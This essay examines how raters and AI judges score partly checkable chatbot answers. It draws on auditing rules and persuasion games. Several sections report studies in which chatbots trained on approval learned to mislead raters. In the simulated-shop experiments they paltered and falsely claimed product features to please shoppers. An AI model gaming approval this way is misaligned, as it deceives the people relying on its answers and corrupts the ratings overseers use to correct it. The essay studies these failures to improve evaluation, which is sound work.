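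Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot votes, using a newer model and showing both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they again left out some of the text, as the original had, but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Other changes to the set-up must therefore explain part of the difference. They didn't rerun the human study or the other two versions, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

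In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check it. But the raters in their study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to represent. Their question-answering results are good evidence of what can happen when a reward contains almost no information about correctness, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

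The programming result holds up better, because rewarding code that passes two simple tests plausibly imitates what the raters did. Still, cuts affected roughly a third of the programming prompts, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. In the forum version of their critique, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming effect.

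### Paltering in a simulated shop

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot had a list of each product's features, while the shopper could see at most the prices. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, stood in for the human shopper and rated the service. The true value of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the feature the shopper needed. If it had the feature, the value was the lowest price among products with that feature, divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

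As training continued, satisfaction rose while the true value fell. In one of the main experiments, the true value ended below zero, meaning the simulated shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When shoppers found out whether the product met their need before rating the conversation, the true value rose instead.

In a later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the team used an AI judge to look for paltering, or misleading with true statements, in what these chatbots had learned to say. In one example, a shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The chatbot's list shows that the $302 model has one but doesn't specify the filter in the $268 model. Before training, the chatbot recommends the $302 model. After training, it promotes the $268 model as an option that "may meet your requirement" and correctly mentions that it is bagless.

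Paltering increased by 57.8% (apparently percentage points) in the shop, by 7.9% on a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, and by 4.1% on political questions. The chatbots had trained in the shop, so paltering seems to have spread only weakly to other subjects.

Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each misleading tactic lowered the value of the shopper's decision, with the other tactics held constant. The estimate for paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after, while the estimate for unverified claims hardly changed (−0.58 before and −0.53 after). This regression doesn't prove that paltering caused the bad purchases, because replies that paltered may have differed in other ways.

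Another measure compared what the chatbots claimed with what they answered when asked separately about the same feature. Liang and colleagues calculated a "Bullshit Index",

$$1-|r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the probability that a chatbot gives to a statement being true and whether it tells the shopper that the statement is true. The index is near 0 when claims closely follow those probabilities and near 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. A chatbot that consistently said the opposite of its own estimate would also score near 0, so the index measures indifference to truth rather than dishonesty in general.

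These measures have serious weaknesses. The probabilities come from the first word or digit of a multiple-choice answer, which may not capture what a model represents as true. People also disagreed about what counts as paltering. When ten people judged each of 30 scenarios, their agreement was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority in 70% of the scenarios. It always matched when at least eight of the ten people agreed, but those were the easy cases. The chatbots were also small and much less capable than current ones.

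Another problem is that the shoppers couldn't check any of the products' features, and the trained chatbots often lied about them. When the cheapest product lacked the required feature, one chatbot claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. A rater who looked up the product would have caught these lies. If raters did so regularly, training might replace the false claims with more paltering, just as the experts in the market game replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. Nobody has tested that with these chatbots.

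### Are confirmed facts the cause?

These experiments show that training on flawed approval can make errors more persuasive, at least in small models and under some rewards. That confirmed facts contribute to this in ordinary training is an inference. The programming raters confirmed that programs passed their tests, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with raters who couldn't run tests. People who only read the programs might have been fooled even more often.

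A direct test could extend the missing experiment on checking, using answers whose facts and reasoning vary independently. Researchers would train one chat model on votes from raters who looked up the facts and another on votes from raters who only read the answers, then ask specialists to score both models' reasoning. The first model would probably get more facts right, which would be an improvement. If its reasoning were worse than the second model's, the checks would have shifted training away from reasoning. If its reasoning were just as good, the formula above would overstate the danger of checking facts.

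### Do automated judges avoid the problem?

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to score answers, because models are cheaper than people and can read long texts in seconds. Models don't get tired, but they can still give an unsound argument a high score because it is convincing.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave AI judges answers to 500 factual questions, with or without the reasoning that led to them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were right. The table shows the judges' errors, recalculated as a share of the wrong answers and a share of the right answers.

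| AI judge | Wrong answers accepted without reasoning | Wrong answers accepted with reasoning | Right answers rejected without reasoning | Right answers rejected with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost any answer when it was shown the reasoning. The two strongest judges used the reasoning to find errors, but also rejected more correct answers. Even strong judges accepted more answers when a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. The judges weren't allowed to reason before giving a verdict, which probably made their verdicts worse, and newer judges may do better.

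One of their experiments suggests that not every true detail makes an argument more convincing. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When these came at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the answers, compared with 49% for the original reasoning, and Qwen3-8B accepted 61% instead of 91%. Irrelevant neuroscience had raised people's ratings of circular explanations, but it at least concerned the subject. A patient count also fits the subject of medical advice, whereas a fact about the Earth's orbit is plainly out of place in an answer about a pop song.

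Checking every fact separately can miss errors in the argument as a whole. FactScore, a widely used method, has a language model split a text into single facts, check each one against a source and report the share that are correct. This sets the weight on reasoning in the formula above to zero, so the glipizide answer would score five out of five.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie to expose this weakness. They started with 1,303 summaries of stories and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each one, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in which they happened in that order. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. Each event in the false version is still true, but the outing now comes first, so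 Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

FactScore had an AUC of 0.50 on these texts, no better than guessing. The best judge that read each account as a whole, GPT-4o-mini, managed 0.64. Zheng and colleagues then designed a checker called DoveScore, which also tests the order of events:

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the text's facts that are events, $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and $S_O$ is the share of pairs of correct events that appear in the right order. Suppose 60% of the facts are events, every fact is correct, and 60% of the pairs are in the wrong order. FactScore would give the text a perfect 1, while DoveScore would give it $0.6\times 1\times 0.4+0.4\times 1=0.64$.

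DoveScore's AUC was still only 0.65. Software wrote all the false accounts, and the judges were older models, so the results don't show how current judges would handle misleading texts written by people. They do show why checking facts separately can't be enough. DoveScore also checks one relation between facts, their order in time, but the glipizide answer gets a different relation wrong, the one between a general goal and a particular patient. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which language models draw unsupported conclusions from collections of accurate posts.

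Giving the judge web access helps only if it checks more than whether the sources exist. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions to ten models with web search and evaluated 761,495 of the citations in their answers. In 30.6% of these citations, the answer distorted the page or credited it with something it didn't contain. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers had at least one citation with one of these problems or to a page whose purpose didn't fit the question. An AI judge made these classifications, and it agreed well with people on samples of 200.

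A rater or judge who only opens the link would miss nearly all of these problems, because the pages are real. Reading the page would reveal a distortion but might not reveal that the source is unsuitable. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misrepresented its sources 12.3% of the time. Citations failed on all three grounds at once in 0.42% of cases, the rate expected if the failures were independent. So for these citations, passing one check gave a judge little or no basis for scoring the others.

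Seo and colleagues studied finished products, so their results can't show that training on ratings caused the failures. Differences between companies accounted for 88–96% of the variation in citation quality between models, and models from the same company tended to cite similar kinds of pages. That makes the companies' search systems a likely cause, although the companies may also train their models differently. Better ratings alone might therefore not fix many of these failures.

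## How should a rater who can check only part of an answer choose the checks and score the rest?

A rater can choose her checks at random, so that every checkable claim is equally likely to be checked. Suppose an answer contains ten checkable claims and one is false. If she checks three, she has a 70% chance of missing the false one, because seven claims stay unchecked. She would have to check nine for a 90% chance of finding it.

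In a much longer answer where one claim in ten is false, the chance that $n$ random checks all come back clean is about

$$0.9^n,$$

or 73% for three checks and 59% for five. It takes 22 checks to bring it below 10%. The same arithmetic limits what she can learn from a clean result. If 45% of the claims were false, five random checks would still all pass 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard five clean searches rule out only error rates above about 45%. She may have other reasons to think that the rate is much lower, such as the source's record, but the five searches don't provide them.

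### What auditors may conclude from a few checks

Accountants who audit US public companies test a fraction of the entries in the books and then give an opinion on the whole. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, allows them to test every item, pick specific items or draw a sample. They can pick items that look suspicious, have a history of errors or matter most to the question, but results from hand-picked items "cannot be projected to the entire population".

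Whatever made the auditor pick an item may also affect the chance that it is wrong. A rater who checks the three strangest claims in an answer and finds two errors shouldn't conclude that two thirds of the answer is wrong, and one who checks the three easiest claims and finds no errors shouldn't conclude that the rest is right. In an older version of its sampling rules, the PCAOB wrote that all items should have an opportunity to be selected, and named random selection as one way to achieve this.

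Even a random draw from the five checkable claims in the diabetes answer doesn't meet that condition for the whole answer, because it excludes the step from "many adults" to this woman of 82, which a rater can't look up the way she can look up a patient count. From the sample alone, the rater can draw conclusions about the other checkable claims but not about the reasoning. To infer anything further, she has to consider what the facts show about the source, as in the earlier worked example with careful and careless sources.

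A bigger sample wouldn't help with this. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, distinguishes the risk of an unlucky sample from the risk of using the wrong test. An auditor can examine every item and still miss the problem if the test can't detect it. For example, confirming the customer debts recorded in a company's books won't reliably reveal debts missing from the books. Likewise, confirming every claim in the diabetes answer wouldn't reveal that it omits the looser goal for older people with several illnesses.

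Auditors may also combine methods, and a rater could do the same. She could check every claim that the conclusion depends on, then a random sample of the other claims, and use only that sample to estimate how accurate those other claims are. These are professional rules, not experimental results, and they weren't written for chatbots. But they address the same mistake of treating a convenient set of checks as representative of the whole.

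### If the writer knows what the rater can check

Random sampling works well when errors can fall anywhere in an answer. But a writer who wants approval and knows how the rater checks can keep the checkable parts accurate, just as the embedded liars told the truth about most of their day. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2003) worked out how a listener should respond to this.

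In their model, a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept it depends on two qualities that the speaker knows, but the listener can check only one of them. For instance, a job applicant describes how well he did in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of his former bosses. The listener commits to a rule in advance, and the speaker then sends whatever message is most likely to get the request accepted. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals count as equally bad.

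Suppose a request has two qualities, each a number between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and it deserves acceptance if the numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than check one quality and accept if it is at least 1/2. She errs a quarter of the time, wrongly accepting an eighth of all requests because the unchecked number is too low and wrongly refusing another eighth because it is high enough.

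She can do better by letting the speaker choose which quality to show her and demanding a higher number. If she accepts whenever the speaker can show a quality of at least $z$, where $z$ is 1/2 or more, her error rate is

$$(1-z)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(2z-1)^2.$$

Here $(1-z)^2$ is the chance of accepting a request with one high number and a total below 1. The rest is the chance of refusing a request with two middling numbers that add up to at least 1. The combined chance of error is smallest at $z=2/3$, where it equals $1/9+1/18=1/6$.

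No rule can have an error rate below 1/6 in this example. Suppose there is one deserving request and two undeserving ones, each of which matches the deserving one on a different quality. If the listener hears the deserving speaker's message and refuses, she makes a mistake. If she checks a quality, finds it as described and accepts, the undeserving speaker who shares that quality could have sent the same message and been accepted too. Her chances of error on the three requests therefore add up to at least 1, and Glazer and Rubinstein show that this rules out an overall error rate below 1/6.

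Checking a random quality does worse here. Half of all requesters are undeserving, and each can pass half the time by telling the truth about one quality and lying about the other. The error rate is therefore 1/4 again.

In other cases random checks are best. Suppose a listener should accept a request only if at least two of its three qualities are good, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The listener asks the speaker to name two good qualities and checks one of them at random. Requests with only one good quality, which make up three of the eight combinations, are accepted half the time, so the listener's error rate is 3/16. The best fixed rule accepts any request whose first or second quality is shown to be good. It wrongly accepts the two combinations in which only the first or only the second quality is good, so its error rate is 4/16.

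Random checks have a bigger advantage in another example, where a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony could take any of ten equally likely values, the judge makes 9 errors per 100 cases with the best fixed rule and 5 with a random check. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misreport one of them, and when the check is random, the lawyer can't know which one the judge will investigate.

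Glazer and Rubinstein prove that fixed thresholds are enough when all combinations are equally likely, higher numbers always count in the request's favour, and the undeserving requests form a convex region. In a convex region, any request on a straight line between two undeserving ones is also undeserving. This last condition may fail when an answer needs both sound facts and sound reasoning. An answer with superb facts and terrible reasoning is undeserving, and so is one with the reverse, but an answer halfway between them may be good enough at both.

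Their argument still gives a simple result if facts and reasoning can each only be sound or unsound. Of 100 hypothetical answers, 50 are sound in both, 30 only in their facts, 10 only in their reasoning, and 10 in neither. Every writer claims that both are sound, and the rater can check only one of the two.

| Rule | Wrong decisions per 100 answers |
| --- | --- |
| Reject everything | 50 |
| Always check the facts | 30 |
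| Check one or the other at random | 20 |
| Always check the reasoning | 10 |

No rule can get below 10 with these numbers. A rater with one perfect check should therefore test the part that is more often the only one wrong. For medical answers this is probably the reasoning, which was the more common failure in the English medication reviews.

That advice depends on a perfect check, and a lay rater's check of medical reasoning is far from perfect. The model also treats the quality of the answers as fixed. If a company trains on the ratings and its raters check only reasoning, factual errors will go unpenalized, and the group of 10 may grow. An occasional fact check that the writer can't predict would guard against this, though it makes the ratings slightly worse in the short run.

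### When one random check is enough

The listener in that model only has to accept or refuse. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found that a single check can sometimes make the speaker reveal everything.

Suppose a job candidate would score 0.8 in maths and 0.2 in coding, and wants the firm to think his total is as high as possible. The firm asks him what share of the total comes from maths, then tests maths with that probability and coding otherwise. If he truthfully reports 80%, the firm can work out the other score from either test, and it infers a total of 1. If he reports 50%, the firm infers a total of 1.6 from a maths test or 0.4 from a coding test. The two tests are equally likely, so the average inferred total is still 1 and the lie gains him nothing.

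This works because the candidate's payoff is the sum of his skills. For two qualities, Carroll and Egorov prove that random checks can reveal everything if and only if the payoff from seeming good at both is no greater than the sum of the payoffs from seeming good at each alone. They set the payoff for being good at neither to zero.

The reason is easiest to see with an answer's score. Let a fully sound answer earn 1, an answer with only sound facts earn $g_F$ and an answer with only sound reasoning earn $g_R$. Anyone caught lying earns 0. If the rater checks the facts with probability $p$, a writer with only sound facts who claims both will get 1 with probability $p$, so honesty pays only if $p\le g_F$. A writer with only sound reasoning gets away with the same claim with probability $1-p$, so honesty pays only if $1-p\le g_R$. The rater can satisfy both conditions only if

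$$g_F+g_R\ge 1.$$

An answer that is worthless unless both parts are sound has $g_F=g_R=0$ and fails badly. Each check that the rater uses to deter one kind of liar leaves one fewer to deter the other. The diabetes answer is an example, because accurate facts about the trial don't help a woman who falls again.

The ideal score in the earlier formula, with 0.6 for facts and 0.4 for reasoning, meets the condition exactly. A rater could check facts 60% of the time and reasoning the other 40%, and a writer would have no reason to hide bad reasoning. But the score would still give 0.6 to well-sourced dangerous advice. A company that wants writers to admit weaknesses has to reward answers that admit them, but it may not want to reward those answers much when they give medical advice.

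This method also requires the writer to recognize when its own reasoning is unsound. A chatbot that misapplies a guideline may not be able to do that, and then it can't report the weakness however much the scoring rewards honesty. The rater must also be able to check the reasoning when it is selected for checking, which she usually can't do.

### A check that the writer has steered

Raters don't usually announce a rule and stick to it. In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) studied a buyer who can't commit to a rule in advance and a seller who always wants a sale. The product has several attributes, each good or bad, and the buyer can check one before deciding. In the equilibria they describe, the seller points out the best few attributes without revealing how good they are. The buyer checks one of those and buys the product if that attribute is good.

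In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, each worth 1 to the buyer if it is good, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Suppose the price is 1.5. A buyer who checks a random attribute and buys if it is good will buy 50% of the time. If he instead checks the best attribute, which the seller points out, he will buy 80% of the time, because he refuses only when none of the four is good.

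Steering doesn't hurt the buyer at this price. By the same figures, his average gain is 0.80 with the seller's guidance and 0.75 without it. But he has to interpret the check correctly. The product is worth 3 on average when a randomly chosen attribute turns out to be good, but only 2.5 when the best attribute does. A buyer who treated the seller's choice of attribute as random would therefore overvalue the product by 0.5. This error is inflated trust in the sense used here, and it comes entirely from misunderstanding how he came to check that attribute. A rater who follows the links in an answer is in a similar position, because the writer chose which claims to link.

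Ball and Gao also prove that when a buyer can check only one attribute, the chance that he accepts a product can't rise faster than in proportion to its number of good attributes. If he always accepts a product with six good attributes out of six, he must accept products with five good attributes at least 5/6 of the time on average. This is because the seller of a product with one flaw can send the same message as the seller of a perfect one, and is rejected only if the buyer checks the flawed attribute.

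The model treats all attributes as equally important, but some parts of an answer matter more than others. A rater can't escape the limit on average, but she can choose which kinds of mistakes she makes. If she always tests the step that leads to the recommendation, the flawed answers she accepts will be those with errors such as a wrong date or patient count. Ball and Gao show that similar equilibria exist when the buyer can check several attributes, so a writer can still steer the rater's searches even if she runs a few more.

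### An experiment with two cards

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had 540 people at the University of Nottingham play a game based on Glazer and Rubinstein's model. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards numbered 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in half of the sessions, and at least 9 in the others. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand. Receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

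In some sessions, receivers chose one card to look at before deciding, so they checked a claim themselves. In others, the sender chose which card to reveal, and the game guaranteed that the receiver saw its true value. Receivers in a third group saw neither card.

Receivers made the right decision much more often when they saw a card. With the threshold at 11, they were right 52% of the time with no card, 77% when the sender chose the card and 78% when they chose it themselves. With the threshold at 9, the figures were 64%, 83% and 87%. The differences between the two ways of choosing the card were not statistically significant.

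However, people used the two kinds of check very differently. With the threshold at 11, senders who claimed a good hand and held two different cards revealed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers looked at the card with the higher claim only 65% of the time, as if they were auditing at random. The table shows the outcomes for the hands and the calculated number of wrong decisions that receivers avoided or added by choosing the card themselves.

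| Hand | Rounds | Accepted when the sender chose | Accepted when the receiver chose | Wrong decisions when the receiver chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad, with a card of 7 or more | 218 | 67.9% | 44.0% | 52 fewer |
| Bad, with no such card | 591 | 13.9% | 22.8% | 53 more |
| Good, with a card of 7 or more | 580 | 86.9% | 88.4% | 9 fewer |
| Good, with no such card | 51 | 43.1% | 68.6% | 13 fewer |

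An answer with correct facts and bad reasoning is most like a bad hand with one strong card. When senders chose what to reveal, they got more than two thirds of these hands accepted, mostly by showing the strong card and exaggerating the weak one. When receivers chose instead, they caught many of these lies, but they lost that advantage by accepting more bad hands with no strong card.

Those extra mistakes happened because receivers were lenient once they had confirmed a claim. They rejected 95% of hands after catching a false claim, but usually accepted when the card matched, even if its number was low. Burdea and colleagues suggest that doing the checking may have given receivers an "illusion of control", meaning too much faith in their own audit, but didn't test that explanation. The leniency did little harm because receivers had already caught some bad hands when senders lied about the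 checked card. Among the hands that passed, even a card as low as 3 left the chance of a good hand near 50%.

Trust may also have spilled over to the unseen card. When receivers chose the check, each extra point the sender claimed for the unseen card raised the chance of acceptance by about 6 percentage points, with the visible card and other factors held constant. When senders chose, the increase was about 1 percentage point and not reliably different from zero. Some of that trust may have been justified, since many senders told the truth. The game also involves only numbers and no reasoning, so it can't show whether confirmed facts make people believe a bad argument, and that experiment is still missing.

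Burdea and colleagues calculated how other strategies would have done against the same senders. If receivers had checked a random card and accepted whenever the claim about it was true and the claimed total was at least 11, they would have decided correctly 79% of the time. Checking the card with the higher claim, and also requiring it to be at least 7, would have raised this to 85%, almost the best possible. Receivers could therefore have gained more from a stricter standard than they did from choosing which card to check. They needed to consider whether the card was high enough to make a good hand likely, as well as whether the sender had reported it truthfully.

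### Choosing claims that the conclusion depends on

A rater can apply the same standard to an answer by asking whether the recommendation would change if a given claim were false. If the trial had 2,867 patients instead of 3,867, the advice about glipizide would be no better or worse. If tighter control had not reduced complications, the case for a higher dose would fail, so the 25% figure deserves a check. The general goal of below 7% matters too.

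The answer's most important claim, which it never states, is that this goal suits a frail woman of 82 whose blood sugar keeps dropping too low. For almost any advice, even a rater without medical training can ask whether it applies to the person who asked. A search for the HbA1c goal "for older adults with low blood sugar" would probably find the looser goal, which a search for the answer's own wording could miss.

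Auditing rules support using a limited number of checks this way. The PCAOB tells auditors that more evidence of the same type can't make up for evidence of poor quality, and that the relevance of evidence depends on its relationship to the claim being tested. A sixth confirmed fact about the UK trial would be more evidence of the same type. The rules don't show how much choosing relevant checks helps.

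Software may be able to prompt such questions. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser tool that highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests searches and asks questions that challenge the text. In a study with 18 people, the tool made users more attentive to what they read, and some preferred its suggested searches to their own. Closer attention doesn't guarantee better verdicts, though, and the tool's language model identified fallacies with only 84% accuracy on average.

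### Scoring facts and reasoning separately

In the earlier formula, the rater couldn't judge the reasoning, so she used her score for the facts in its place. Separate scores for facts and reasoning would at least make her state an opinion of the reasoning. They would also let a company check whether her two scores are more closely correlated than a specialist's.

But separate scales don't remove the halo effect. Raters in Thorndike's study and in the research on job performance scored each quality separately, and the researchers still found signs of halo. Neither study compared separate scales with a single overall score, so we can't tell from them whether separate scales reduce halo.

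Scoring the reasoning before looking anything up might do more, because successful searches then can't influence that score, although exact figures in the answer still could. Using two people would separate the judgments further. One would check the facts, and the other would assume they are all true and judge only whether the advice follows for this patient. Both ideas follow from how spillover is supposed to work, but they need testing.

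Auditors make a similar distinction when a company relies on a specialist, such as someone who values its property. Under the PCAOB rules, they test the accuracy of the company's data, judge whether the specialist's important assumptions are reasonable, and evaluate whether the methods suit the circumstances, which includes whether the specialist applied the data and assumptions appropriately. The diabetes answer would pass on its data but fail on its assumption that the general goal fits this patient, and more accurate figures would not make up for that.

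That leaves the question of what score to give reasoning that the rater still can't judge. An average for similar answers is a better guess than the fact score. Suppose that average is 0.5. As before, she perceives a fifth of the reasoning's quality and has to fill in the other four fifths, so her score becomes

$$S=0.6F+0.4(0.2R+0.8\times 0.5).$$

The answer recommending more glipizide, with $F=1$ and $R=0.1$, now gets 0.77 instead of 0.93. The safer answer with the wrong date, with $F=0.8$ and $R=0.9$, gets 0.71 instead of 0.81. This roughly halves the gap, but she would still vote for the dangerous advice. A neutral guess removes the inflation from the facts, but to reverse her vote she would also need to perceive more than 37.5% of the reasoning's quality, instead of 20%.

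If the rater knows from experience that accurate sources of this kind also reason better, she can raise the average a little if her checks find no errors, by the amount the Bayesian calculation supports. Otherwise she should leave the average unchanged.

### Recording what nobody checked

A rater who marks only the errors she found can mislead readers of her notes, who may assume that the unmarked claims passed her check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) using warnings on news headlines. Participants did no checking themselves, but saw fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines and no labels on others.

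In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. Both increases were statistically significant but tiny. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

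The effect was larger in a second study of 1,568 people, though it measured willingness to share headlines rather than belief in them. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a bold "FALSE" stamp, people were willing to share 36.2% of the false headlines without one, compared with 29.8% of false headlines when none had a stamp.

Participants may have been reasoning sensibly. They had learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and stamped only the false ones. If a reader starts out thinking that a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and the fact-checkers make no mistakes, the chance after seeing no stamp is

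$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.25}=0.8.$$

In the experiment, 16 of the 20 headlines without a stamp were true, but the four false ones got the same benefit. A reader of a rater's notes will make a similar inference about the unmarked parts, and it will be wrong if the rater never examined them.

Pennycook and colleagues also tried a remedy. Another group saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines as well as "FALSE" stamps on the false ones, and learned that a headline with neither was unchecked. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than when no headline had a stamp.

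This supports recording which parts of an answer are confirmed, wrong or unchecked. A display such as "5/5 claims verified" would need a second line stating that nobody had checked the recommendation. The experiment involved separate headlines rather than parts of one argument, and it didn't test whether writing "unchecked" makes a rater more careful with her own score. Lim and colleagues report a similar concern that readers would trust whatever the fallacy tool failed to highlight.

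The record also matters for training, because a vote alone doesn't show whether the rater relied on the reasoning or on five correct facts. With the record, a company could use a lay rater's fact score and either exclude her guess about the reasoning or send the reasoning to someone else to judge. Google's reported instruction that raters note when they lack expertise would help in the same way if the company used the notes.

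### When to send the reasoning to an expert

An inaccurate check of the reasoning can be worse than a good check of the facts. In the example of 100 answers, always checking the facts led to 30 wrong decisions. Suppose a rater checks the reasoning instead and judges it correctly with probability $c$, whether it is sound or not. She will make

$$90-80c$$

wrong decisions. At 70% accuracy that is 34, so she would do better to look up the facts. At 75% the two methods tie, and a specialist who is right 95% of the time would make only 14. These numbers are invented, but they show why telling lay raters to concentrate on the reasoning could backfire.

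The best evidence that experts would judge reasoning better comes from the studies in which irrelevant neuroscience in a text swayed laypeople more than experts. But some experienced participants in Väth and colleagues' study gave circular explanations good marks, so a qualification in roughly the right field doesn't guarantee that a rater will judge reasoning well.

Not every answer needs expert review. The PCAOB requires auditors to get more persuasive evidence about a specialist's work when the risk of error is higher, when the work matters more to the conclusion, and when the audited company has more influence over the specialist. A company collecting ratings could apply the same principle by paying for expert review where a mistake could hurt someone, or where two answers agree on the facts but recommend different things. The two answers about glipizide meet the first condition because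 the wrong choice could lead to another fall.

Dividing the work would also reduce the cost of expert review, because a lay rater can confirm details such as the date of a trial or the number of patients. At the rate advertised for attorneys, spending five minutes on a legal answer's reasoning instead of 15 on the whole answer would cut the cost from $100 to about $33. Whether five minutes is enough will depend on the answer. If the conclusion relies on a doubtful fact, the specialist should be able to send that fact back for another check.
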